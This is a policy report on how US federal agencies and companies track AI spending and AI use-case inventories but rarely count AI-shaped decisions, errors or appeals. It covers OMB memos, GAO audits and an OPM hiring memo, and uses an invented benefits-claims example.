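# Why institutions track AI spending but not AI-driven decisions

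## What is the difference between tracking spending, systems and decisions?

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and which travellers to search. Sometimes the software makes the decision by itself. More often it gives a score or a recommendation, and a person acts on it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats both as automated decision-making, because in both a decision about somebody's rights, interests or entitlements is based at least partly on a machine's output.

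An institution that uses AI in its decisions can track its AI spending, systems and decisions. Spending records show what it paid for AI. Systems records list its AI tools and what each one is for. Decision records show how many decisions those tools shaped, how often staff went along with the tools, and how many of the decisions turned out wrong. Different officials keep these records for different readers, and a complete record of one is little help in understanding the others.

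In the US federal government, spending counts are by far the oldest, because agencies may spend only what Congress allows. Counts of AI systems date from a 2020 executive order and come from a yearly AI use case inventory, which lists the specific purposes for which each agency uses AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the 2025 total at more than 3,600 entries. Counts of decisions are much harder to find.

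In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers said that Congress could not see the military's use of AI in enough detail to know whether a person approved every strike. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he told NOTUS for *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

### One purchase, from appropriation to effect

Suppose a US agency buys a tool to help it process benefit claims. The purchase begins with an appropriation, a law that lets the agency spend up to a stated sum for a stated purpose. Congressional committees see the appropriation, as does the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and sets the rules for the AI inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, sees it too. But an appropriation account typically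 covers several activities or projects, according to GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), so a tool costing a few million dollars can be part of a far larger sum without being named.

Next a contracting officer signs a contract with a vendor. This step produces the most records, including the specification, price, invoices and payment vouchers. Contracting and finance staff see these records, and auditors can request them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists procurement documents among the likely federal records, which by law an agency may destroy only on an approved schedule.

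Once staff start to use the tool, it becomes a system that the agency has to list in its inventory. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires every agency to have a Chief AI Officer, who maintains the inventory. The public can read most of the entries, but they are only weakly linked to spending. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked agencies for the contract number of any system that a contractor had developed, but its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asked for the vendor's name instead.

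When the tool scores a claim, the claims examiner sees the score on a screen and the vendor may hold a copy, but it is less certain that the agency keeps one. The title of Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) gives the main point of a memo the National Archives issued on 21 August 2026. An AI output probably becomes a federal record once the agency saves it in its own systems and uses it for official business. If the output stays on an outside company's platform, the agency has not necessarily "received" it. Two agencies with the same tool could therefore hold quite different evidence. An agency may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to make a later record, as soon as the later one exists. There is a good case for keeping a score longer if it helped cause someone to lose a benefit, since the National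 Archives also tells agencies to protect the rights of the people their actions affect, but each agency decides this for itself.

The examiner accepts or rejects the tool's recommendation. A supervisor may review some of these choices, and the case file records the result. The file may well not show whether the examiner read the claim or agreed because that was quicker. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) says that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, and less often the step in between. Brandes offers this as an observation, without a survey to support it, but it is consistent with the rest of the chain.

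The effect comes last, such as when a claimant loses a payment and perhaps appeals. The claimant sees only their own case, and appeal officers see only the people who appeal.

So outsiders can see the spending, insiders can see the systems, and each person affected sees only a single decision. Normally nobody is responsible for adding up the decisions. Cobbe and colleagues divide the same process into twelve steps, from procurement to audit and disclosure, and argue that each step needs its own records. When people use the system, they insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

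### What decision-level accounting means

Decision-level accounting means keeping a record of each decision that AI helped to make, and totalling those records so that an overseer can check how many decisions there were and how many were wrong. Each decision record holds the inputs, the AI's output, what the person did with it, and the outcome. An audit trail (a log of what users and systems did) can supply part of this. For example, it may show that an examiner opened a flagged claim and pressed "deny" nine seconds later, but it won't show whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

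The definition depends partly on who the overseer is. Brandes and Cobbe et al. both build on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify some conduct, and a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Different forums need different things. A court hearing one claimant's case needs one good record, while a committee deciding whether to keep paying for the tool needs totals, and forty thousand excellent records are of little use to it until someone adds them up. Cobbe et al. warn that recording everything indiscriminately can leave an institution's reviewers with too much to sift.

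Brandes states that a mistaken decision can still have a sufficient record, meaning one that is true and that a reader can use to explain the decision, see its limits, retrace it and challenge it. To count the mistaken decisions, somebody has to go back and judge them against the programme's rules.

People often confuse tracking decisions with explaining how a model works. Much of the research on accountable AI has gone into explanation, producing methods that show, for instance, which features of a claim raised its score. Cobbe and colleagues accept that such methods can be useful, but object that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose somebody chose for it, in bad assumptions about its use, or in the people working around it. An explanation might correctly show that the tool flagged a claim because the claimant had changed address twice. It would not show whether the examiner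 checked the claim, or how many other people who had moved house lost their benefits that month. An agency can also find out that one denial in ten is wrong without understanding the model, by re-examining denied claims. Explanations become useful when the agency wants to know why the errors happen, and Brookings points out that a decision nobody can explain or reproduce is harder to audit.

Approving a system before use is also different from tracking its decisions. OMB sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which includes a summary of direct costs and expected savings. An independent reviewer inside the agency must examine the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. These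 steps come before the first real claim, so they produce a forecast of how the tool will behave. Once the tool is running, OMB's further requirements include periodic human review "where feasible" and a way for people to appeal. An agency that did this thoroughly would be partway to decision-level accounting, but it would still have no duty to publish a total.

### An invented example

In an invented example with made-up numbers, an agency pays $6 million for a tool that looks for ineligible benefit claims. The tool takes up one row in the agency's AI inventory. In a year it scores 800,000 claims and flags 40,000 of them. Staff accept 95% of the flags, so they deny 38,000 claims and override the tool on the other 2,000. If 10% of the denials are wrong, 3,800 people lose money they were entitled to.

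| Figure | In the budget? | In the inventory row? | Where an overseer would have to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million paid | Yes, though perhaps inside a larger account | No | The contract |
| 1 AI use case | No | Yes | The inventory |
| 800,000 claims scored | No | No | The tool's logs |
| 40,000 claims flagged | No | No | The tool's logs |
| 38,000 flags accepted | No | No | Case files, matched to the flags |
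| 2,000 flags overridden | No | No | Case files, matched to the flags |
| 3,800 wrong denials | No | No | A second examination of denied claims |

Neither the budget nor the inventory row contains any of the figures after the first two. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, so this agency would have to complete the fuller version of the form. That version has fields for the vendor's name, a description of the outputs, whether the agency tested the tool, whether a monitoring process exists, and whether people can appeal. Even if the agency could truthfully answer yes to the last three, the row would have no space for how many people appealed or what the monitoring found.

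If 1% of the denials were wrong instead of 10%, the tool would harm 380 people instead of 3,800. The budget line and the inventory row would stay the same, so neither shows how many people the tool harms.

Some of the missing figures would mislead an overseer who saw only one of them. The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the responsible person rejects, is 5% here, which could mean that the tool hardly ever errs or that staff miss most of its errors. If staff were right in all 2,000 overrides, the tool wrongly flagged 5,800 claims (the 2,000 they caught plus the 3,800 they missed). That is 14.5% of its flags, and staff caught only about a third of its mistakes. Appeal figures can also mislead. If one in five of the wrongly denied claimants appeals and wins, the agency records 760 reversals, or 2% of its denials, and may conclude that the system is working well.

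It is also unclear how many decisions the example contains. The tool flagged 40,000 claims and passed over another 760,000, which made an examiner less likely to look at those closely. If passing over a claim counts as a decision, the total is 800,000. OMB's definition of AI risks includes cases where nobody notices that a decision took place, such as when an application "silently declines to take an action". An agency that counted only the flags would not learn how many ineligible claims the tool let through.

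The example assumes that the agency knows the $6 million figure, but real agencies may not. OMB's 2025 memo still gave Chief AI Officers the task of supporting "agency efforts to track AI spending", which suggests the tracking was not yet in good order. The familiar complaint that institutions know what they spend on AI but not what it decides therefore rests on a premise about spending that needs testing first.

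## How well is AI spending itself tracked?

US civilian agencies only partly track their AI spending. The government knows its total contract spending, and an auditor can trace any payment to a contract, but it is much less clear how much of that money buys AI. There seems to be no official total for the AI that agencies buy, and unofficial totals differ by billions of dollars. Many companies cannot see their full AI costs either.

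### From appropriation to award data

An agency draws on its appropriation when it makes an obligation, a binding commitment to pay, usually by signing a contract or placing an order under one. It may not pay the money out until months later. Agencies report their awards to the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's contract database, with a short description and an industry code. The database shows how much the agency has obligated so far and the contract's potential value, which is the total if the agency used the whole contract.

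Congress sets appropriations and agencies report awards, so total federal contract spending has a firm limit. Bloomberg Government projected that it would pass $1 trillion for the first time in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026). Information technology (IT) spending also has a total. The White House requested $75.7 billion for civilian agencies in fiscal 2027, up from $67.9 billion, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*.

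The closest official figure for federal AI spending covers only research. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, put it at $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025. *AI Contracts and Federal Procurement* (2025), a blog post by the contractor-advice firm USFCR, treats that number as everything agencies spend on AI, but the figure would not include a chatbot an agency bought for its staff.

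Award data also contain mistakes. Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, reports in *Defense and Aerospace Contracting is Poised for Future Growth* that State Department staff once entered the ceilings of eight awards as obligations, then cancelled all but $70,800 of the sum. Deltek's *What Interior's Newest AI Tools Mean for Federal Contractors* describes an inspector general's finding that Interior Department staff had misclassified some IT purchases and had not identified others as IT at all. Errors like these can be corrected because the contracts still exist to check the entries against.

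### Why AI is hard to pick out

A budget line with AI in its name may also cover other software. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) processes benefit claims, like the invented agency with the $6 million tool. Its fiscal 2027 request includes $130 million for "automation and artificial intelligence" in claims processing, Government Executive (2026) reported. The line does not separate AI from older software that follows fixed rules.

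Deltek's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists AI items agency by agency and, probably wisely, gives no government-wide total. The Environmental Protection Agency requests $202 million for AI in rulemaking, permitting, sorting public comments and "other programmatic needs". The FBI requests $166 million for AI-powered capabilities, to be built by improving its existing platforms. The immigration courts plan to use AI in four areas, but Deltek gives no dollar amount for them.

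A good deal of AI never gets its own budget line or contract. The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* draws on conversations with more than fifty public-sector practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. They described staff using AI through cloud and office software that the organisation already had, and AI arriving through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features built into existing tools. The conversations show that these routes exist, but not how much AI comes in through each.

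Discounts can also hide AI use in spending data. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). The previous price was $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have gone from paying $191,000 a year to paying $1, without using the product any less.

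The $1 deal ended in September 2026, and its replacement runs until the end of 2028, according to FedScoop. Under the new agreement, which GSA expected to take effect on 1 October, agencies pay half price for what they use, with no minimum. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says the company is also waiving a licence fee of $15 per user a month. So federal spending on ChatGPT will appear to jump in fiscal 2027 even if staff use it no more than before.

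### What the outside totals count

The main recent total comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, Brookings Institution, 2026). They counted new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They found 1,743 contracts, with $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The potential value is a ceiling, and agencies may never spend most of it, but Denford and colleagues sometimes mistakenly call it spending.

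Defence accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of the AI contracts that the search found, which leaves about $1 billion for all the civilian agencies over two and a half years. GSA says its discounted AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion. That estimate presumably depends on what agencies would otherwise have paid, but if it is roughly right, the discounts were worth more than all the civilian contracts combined.

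Searching contract descriptions for mentions of AI misses software that uses AI without mentioning it. It also counts the whole value of a contract even when AI is a small part of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a similar method to find 806 contracts worth $536 million since 2005, and warned that the figure left out key transactions. A 2022 Brookings search found 663 contracts that mentioned AI, but only 504 of them gave a dollar value.

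Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) uses the government's award database to count $5.6 billion in obligations over three years, of which $1.6 billion was civilian. That is nearly $1.9 billion a year. Denford and colleagues' previous batch, which covered January 2022 to September 2023, came to only $675 million. One likely reason for the gap is that Deltek includes new orders under old contracts.

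Deltek's totals for AI spending are hard to reconcile. ExecutiveGov's *Deltek Report* gives $7.7 billion for fiscal 2020 to 2022, while Deltek later gave $4.8 billion for fiscal 2021 to 2023. Both periods include 2021 and 2022, so the totals can agree only if agencies spent $2.9 billion more on AI in 2020 than in 2023. But Deltek reported growth of more than a third within each period, so it more likely changed what it counts. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Market Profile* gives a different figure from both.

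| Source | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ExecutiveGov, reporting Deltek | Fiscal 2020–2022 | $7.7 billion |
| Deltek | Fiscal 2021–2023 | $4.8 billion |
| Deltek | Fiscal 2022–2024 | $5.6 billion |
| Bloomberg Government | Four fiscal years, undated | $8.4 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | January 2022–September 2023 | $0.7 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023–March 2026 | $7.2 billion |

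None of these covers fiscal 2026 or 2027 as a single year. Total spending is bounded and can be audited, but the AI share is an estimate that depends heavily on who chose the search terms.

### Thirteen purchases up close

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) helps explain why the award data are so incomplete. The auditors chose 13 AI acquisitions at the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, VA and GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They picked the cases for variety, so the findings do not generalise to all federal AI buying.

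Some of the purchases began with a need the agency had defined. VA, for instance, awarded a new contract for a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) placed an order under one of GSA's existing contracts for generative AI that helps draft plans to reduce disaster damage. In other cases the vendor proposed the AI. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor offered a chatbot with it, although GSA had not required one. An overseer reading a contract for maintenance software would have little reason to look for AI in it.

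The Defense Department also used "other transaction" agreements, which are mostly exempt from ordinary purchasing rules. GAO had earlier found that these agreements risk reducing transparency. Most of the contracts GAO reviewed were for services, with the vendor continuously supplying AI outputs, so the costs are ongoing.

Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, told GAO that AI costs were hard to understand. Staff on one Army project said buyers tend to count the cost of training a model but forget the computing infrastructure it will need for years afterwards. Another Army team rejected a proposal to license AI targeting software for around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

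None of the four agencies required its officials to write down what they had learned from buying AI. VA dropped its suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because the improvement did not justify the extra cost. It kept no record of the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases with the same aim. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm and flood damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept using the vendor for another twelve months before retiring the tool. GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect such lessons, and they agreed. Without a record of how well a tool worked, the next buyer can learn little from its price.

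### What OMB asks of buyers

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a purchasing memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender 180 days or more after the memo was issued, and to renewals of older ones. Agencies must assemble a team with varied expertise for each purchase, and their contracts must let them monitor the system's performance regularly, for example every quarter. They should ask vendors for transparent pricing and, "to the extent practicable", arrange periodic reviews that weigh the system's value against its risks and running costs.

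The memo suggests that agencies consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features, which could alert an agency to a chatbot it didn't request. But OMB exempts ordinary commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, and any AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work. The exemption is reasonable as purchasing policy, since a spellchecker shouldn't need a committee's approval. But it leaves the AI that is hardest to find in the award data largely outside the purchasing rules.

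The memo also directs GSA to build an online repository where agencies can share contract language and, possibly, the prices they negotiated for common AI systems. Only the executive branch can read it, so Congress and the public cannot use it to compare prices. The memo contains no request for agencies to add up their AI spending.

### Companies and the metered bill

The best recent evidence for companies is KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), an online survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories, run from 28 April to 25 May 2026. All worked at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. 35% said the operating costs of their AI systems were fully visible and actively monitored, 42% called them somewhat visible, 13% saw them only after billing and 8% said they were largely invisible.

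In the United States, KPMG (2026) found that 66% had monitoring dashboards but only 26% had full, real-time visibility. The US sample was 204 leaders at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Enterprise DNA.

KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies manage it badly. But the respondents were rating their own organisations, and senior leaders may not like to admit that they don't know what their AI costs. The true share with full visibility could well be lower than 35%. The same leaders planned to spend an average of $188 million on AI over the next year, so a company can have a large AI budget without a clear view of its running costs.

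AI spending is hard to track partly because vendors are changing how they charge. A licence costs a fixed amount per user, which a finance department can know in advance. Under usage-based pricing, the customer pays by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so the bill depends on how much work staff and software send to the model. The CSR Journal's *Most Companies Don’t Fully Understand Their AI Costs, Survey Finds*, which also draws on KPMG's findings, reports that providers are moving to usage-based pricing and that 22% of companies have little or no understanding of their costs before the invoice arrives. KPMG found that 40% of organisations had set usage or token budgets.

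Usage-based pricing makes the bill harder to predict but more informative, because the vendor has to meter each call to the model to charge for it. If the invented benefits agency paid this way, and its tool made one call per claim, the billing data would show about 800,000 calls, a figure missing from both the budget and the inventory. The charge would be the same whether examiners accepted or overrode the tool's flags, and whether the agency wrongly denied 380 claims or 3,800. If the tool made five calls for a difficult claim and one for an easy claim, the agency couldn't tell from the bill how many claims the tool had scored.

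## What must US agencies report about their AI?

Most US federal agencies describe each of their AI uses in as many as 32 fields of a yearly inventory. No field records the number of decisions, mistakes or appeals. Agencies also judge which of their uses are "high-impact" and so need extra safeguards, using an OMB test that critics dispute.

### From executive order to statute

The inventory began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It required agencies to list their AI use cases and share the lists with other agencies and the public, according to the CIO Council, a body of federal chief information officers. Congress then wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, so a president can no longer end the inventory just by withdrawing the order. Congress left OMB's director to write the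 instructions, and OMB has since added and removed questions without new legislation.

In March 2024, Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, expanded the inventory through *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo known as M-24-10. She told agencies to mark each use that affected people's rights or safety and to report how they managed the risks. By December, they had marked 227 of more than 1,700 uses, according to the CIO Council.

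In April 2025 the second Trump administration replaced Young's memo with M-25-21, which merged the rights and safety labels into a single category, high-impact AI. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB kept the inventory and issued new instructions for 2025. It does not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

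Government Executive (2026) found that OMB is the only office agencies must report to. Congressional committees have to request any information beyond the published list.

### Which uses go on the list

OMB defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Each purpose gets one row, even when the tool is still in development and unused. Agencies must include AI built into other software and should list a use when in doubt.

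OMB counts even very simple machine-learning models as AI, but not software that only follows rules people wrote. So even a program that denies a large number of claims stays off the list if it uses fixed rules.

In 2024, agencies had to keep retired AI tools in their inventories and mark them as no longer in use. Under the OMB guidance for 2025, an agency reports a retired use once, in the year after it was operational, and may then omit it. Anyone who wants to know several years later which tool scored a claim will need an old copy of the inventory.

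The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies submit nothing to the inventory, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Basic and applied research is also exempt, but agencies must still list research meant to produce a tool for their own use, research they have agreed to put into operation, and any AI that already helps to "control or significantly influence" a decision about individuals.

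The number of AI uses an agency reports can depend heavily on which research uses it counts. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the increase to changes in reporting, which now included research uses, and said there had been no major change in how the agency used AI.

OMB also lets agencies report twenty common uses of commercial software by certifying on a form that they have them. The twenty include scheduling meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code, ranking help-desk tickets and unlocking a phone with a face scan. An agency reports each use once, even if many offices do it. OMB says listing every instance would be impracticable because AI has become so common in office software.

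But some of the twenty uses come close to real decisions. A claims examiner who has a chatbot summarise a claimant's medical file is arguably just summarising a lengthy report, so the agency need not give that use its own row unless it considers the use high-impact. The collective entries can also cover a lot of activity. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

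### The 32 fields

For each AI use with its own row, an agency fills in up to 23 general fields, depending on the use's stage and risk. Ten identify and classify the use: its ID, name, agency, bureau, contact email, stage of development, topic and type of AI, whether it is high-impact, and whether to withhold the entry from the public. In three free-text fields, the agency describes the problem it wants to solve, the benefits it expects and the AI's outputs. It then gives the start date, whether a vendor supplied the system and which one, and whether the system has a security authorisation.

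The other seven general fields concern data and code. The agency describes the data behind the model, states whether the system involves personal information, and lists any demographic variables the model uses. It reports whether the project includes custom code, and links to the dataset, the privacy assessment and the source code where these are public.

Nine more fields apply only to high-impact uses that an agency has fully deployed. Seven are multiple-choice questions about whether the agency tested the AI before deployment, completed an impact assessment, had the use independently reviewed, monitors it for harm, trains its operators, and has a fail-safe and an appeal process. In the other two, the agency describes the potential impacts and ticks the steps it took to consult users and the public.

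Agencies do not have to report these nine fields for a high-impact pilot, although it may well handle real claims. OMB also exempts a pilot from the safeguards themselves if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it.

None of the 32 fields takes a quantity as its answer. The table compares five things an overseer might want to know with the closest thing an agency has to report.

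| What an overseer might want to know | Nearest field in the 2025 inventory |
|---|---|
| What does the AI cost? | The vendor's name |
| How many decisions did it shape? | A description of its outputs |
| How often was it wrong? | Whether the agency tested it, and whether it monitors it |
| How often did staff overrule it? | Whether the agency trains its operators |
| How many people appealed, and how many won? | Whether an appeal process exists |

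An agency may volunteer a figure in a free-text field, but OMB does not require one.

Some of the missing figures probably exist inside agencies. OMB requires Chief AI Officers to set up processes to "measure, monitor, and evaluate" how well high-impact AI performs, and the impact assessment must include the cost analysis. But M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish those assessments.

OMB came closer to asking about decisions in 2024. Its reporting fields that year included whether the AI could make a decision with a significant impact on rights or safety "without direct human involvement", and how the agency told people they were dealing with AI. OMB dropped both fields in 2025.

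Young had also required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. M-25-21 keeps human review and appeals "when appropriate", but its minimum practices no longer include that notice. A claimant can still appeal without knowing that AI played a part, but then nobody has much reason to record the appeal as one about AI, so even an agency that wanted to count such appeals would find it hard.

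A short form can reasonably be defended because staff would waste time working out an error rate for a meeting scheduler. That defence is weaker for high-impact uses, which made up 12% of the 2025 inventory according to FedScoop, or roughly 430 entries across the government.

### Waivers and withheld entries

A Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the safeguards for a particular high-impact use. The officer must first conclude in writing that following the safeguard for that system would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct essential agency work. The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year. Agencies must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the justification.

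The withholding rules are strict on paper. Agencies may leave an AI use out of the public inventory if publishing it would conflict with the law or government policy, for example when a freedom-of-information exemption applies. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB does not let agencies withhold an entry merely because the public never interacts with the tool, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment.

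In 2024 agencies, including the Defense Department, also had to publish totals for the AI uses they left off their public inventories. The 2025 guidance requires a count only of withheld uses that have waivers, so readers of a public inventory usually can't tell how many uses are missing.

### The principal-basis test

An agency must complete the nine extra fields and adopt the related safeguards only for uses it considers high-impact. Under OMB's definition, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on something important, such as a person's civil rights, health, safety, or access to credit, housing, a job or government services. OMB presumes fifteen categories of use to be high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and hiring federal staff.

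Young had already used the words "principal basis" before 2025, in the definitions of AI that affects rights or safety. But Young's lists of presumed cases were wider, covering any AI that agencies used to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. In M-25-21 the presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for the decision. Read strictly, it applies only after the agency has decided that the AI is a principal basis, which is the hardest part of classifying it.

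The same memo made it easier to set the presumption aside. In 2024 only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a presumed case did not meet the definition. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the document if it asks. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls this a "more flexible, agency-driven model".

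Under the 2024 wording, the presumption applies to the invented agency's tool because examiners accept 95% of its flags, so it plainly influences outcomes. Under the 2025 wording, the agency might argue that its examiners base each denial on the claimant's file and use the flag only to decide where to look. If an official documents that view, the agency no longer has to report the nine extra fields.

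Agencies have often made this kind of argument. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report on the inventory, told FedScoop that agencies justified many of these determinations with the principal-basis test, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI often informs a person who then decides, and Friedler said it "can be really hard to tell" whether its output was a principal basis for the decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process.

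Friedler is right that the phrase is hard to apply, and OMB's definitions don't explain it. But the same objection applies to the 2024 memo, whose definitions used the phrase too. Friedler's alternative would cover far more, perhaps even software that drafts a denial letter after the examiner has decided.

The totals are also weak evidence that the new test let many uses escape. The high-impact share was 12%, down from roughly 16% for the rights and safety labels in 2024, but the inventory grew so much that the number of such uses seems to have risen. NASA added about 400 entries, at most one of them high-impact, which lowered the share by more than a percentage point.

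The argument for a narrow test is that safeguards take time, and an agency that applies them to everything will apply them badly. OMB tells agencies that risk management should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk". A reviewer with ten serious systems to examine is more likely to look at each one properly than a reviewer with two hundred systems. This reasoning holds as long as the test identifies the serious systems. But OMB's own definition of AI risk includes cases where the AI "merely informs" a decision, and many of those fall outside the test.

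### Hiring as a worked case

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has given the most detailed official interpretation of the test. On 27 August 2026 its director, Scott Kupor, sent agencies a memo on which hiring uses of AI are high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) also encourages agencies to adopt AI at every stage of hiring. OPM consulted OMB, but the memo gives OPM's own views, and agencies still decide for themselves which uses are high-impact.

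Kupor's main argument is that when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. On this reading, agencies can usually treat four uses of AI as not high-impact: drafting job announcements, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analysing completed hiring.

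When AI screens résumés, an official must look at the whole application as well as the AI's summary, and justify the result from the documents. If the AI recommends rejecting someone and the official merely restates its rationale, the AI counts as a principal basis for the decision. The same is true if the official approves scores that nobody can trace back to the applicant's answers. Where officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without checking the record, Kupor wants the agency to treat the use as high-impact, whatever its written procedure.

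Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been too cautious, often assuming that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Employees who try something new risk being accused of misusing AI, while other parts of the agency get the benefits, so many do nothing. Starr bases this on conversations with agencies and doesn't count the projects they held back, but the incentive problem is plausible.

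In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be subject to the safeguards. One example was AI that assesses, summarises and makes recommendations about applicants.

Anex-Ries and Kupor are partly talking about different things, because Kupor's test concerns what justifies a decision and Anex-Ries is worried about what causes it. An official who sees an unfavorable AI summary first may read the application less generously, reject the applicant and cite only the application. The application justifies the rejection, but the official might have decided differently without the summary. An agency could measure that influence by having officials judge some applications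 without the AI's help. It is much harder to measure whether the summary was a principal basis for the decision.

The memo also depends on officials doing work that the AI is supposed to save them. If 600 people apply for a post and each application takes ten minutes to read in full, an official needs 100 hours to read them all, with or without a summary. Under pressure to cut hiring times, some officials will presumably skim, which makes their agency's tool high-impact under Kupor's test.

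To find out whether officials read applications themselves, an agency would need evidence from individual decisions, such as whether the official opened the application before rejecting it. Kupor requires agencies to keep each hiring action "documented and auditable" and to establish the AI's accuracy by sampling, but sampling the AI's summaries doesn't show whether officials read anything else. The model wording for agencies includes a promise to reconsider if audits show that the review is not working as documented. But OMB's requirement for ongoing monitoring no longer applies to a tool once an agency has decided that it is not high-impact, so the agency may never run the audit that would show that the decision was wrong.

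## Have agencies complied?

Agencies publish far more AI inventories than they did in 2022, when most published none. But many entries are incomplete, especially those for high-impact systems, and an agency that ignores the rules risks little more than a critical report. The inventory totals also depend heavily on OMB's definitions, so they are a poor measure of how much AI the government uses.

### The first inventories

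The CIO Council told agencies to post their first inventories by March 2022. That autumn, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for them and reported the results in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They started with a directory of 278 federal agencies and removed those the executive order exempted, such as the Defense Department and the independent regulators. That left 220, counting bureaus separately from their parent departments. For each one, they tried the web address the CIO Council had suggested, then searched the web, the agency's site and the government's AI.gov library.

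The researchers found no inventory for 168 of the 220 agencies, or 76%. Many of those were small and may not have used AI, so the researchers also looked at narrower groups. Of the 37 parent agencies with more than 400 employees, 21 had published no inventory. Even among agencies that an earlier government-commissioned study had found using AI, 47% had not published one. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published an inventory that listed no AI uses, although the earlier study had found some.

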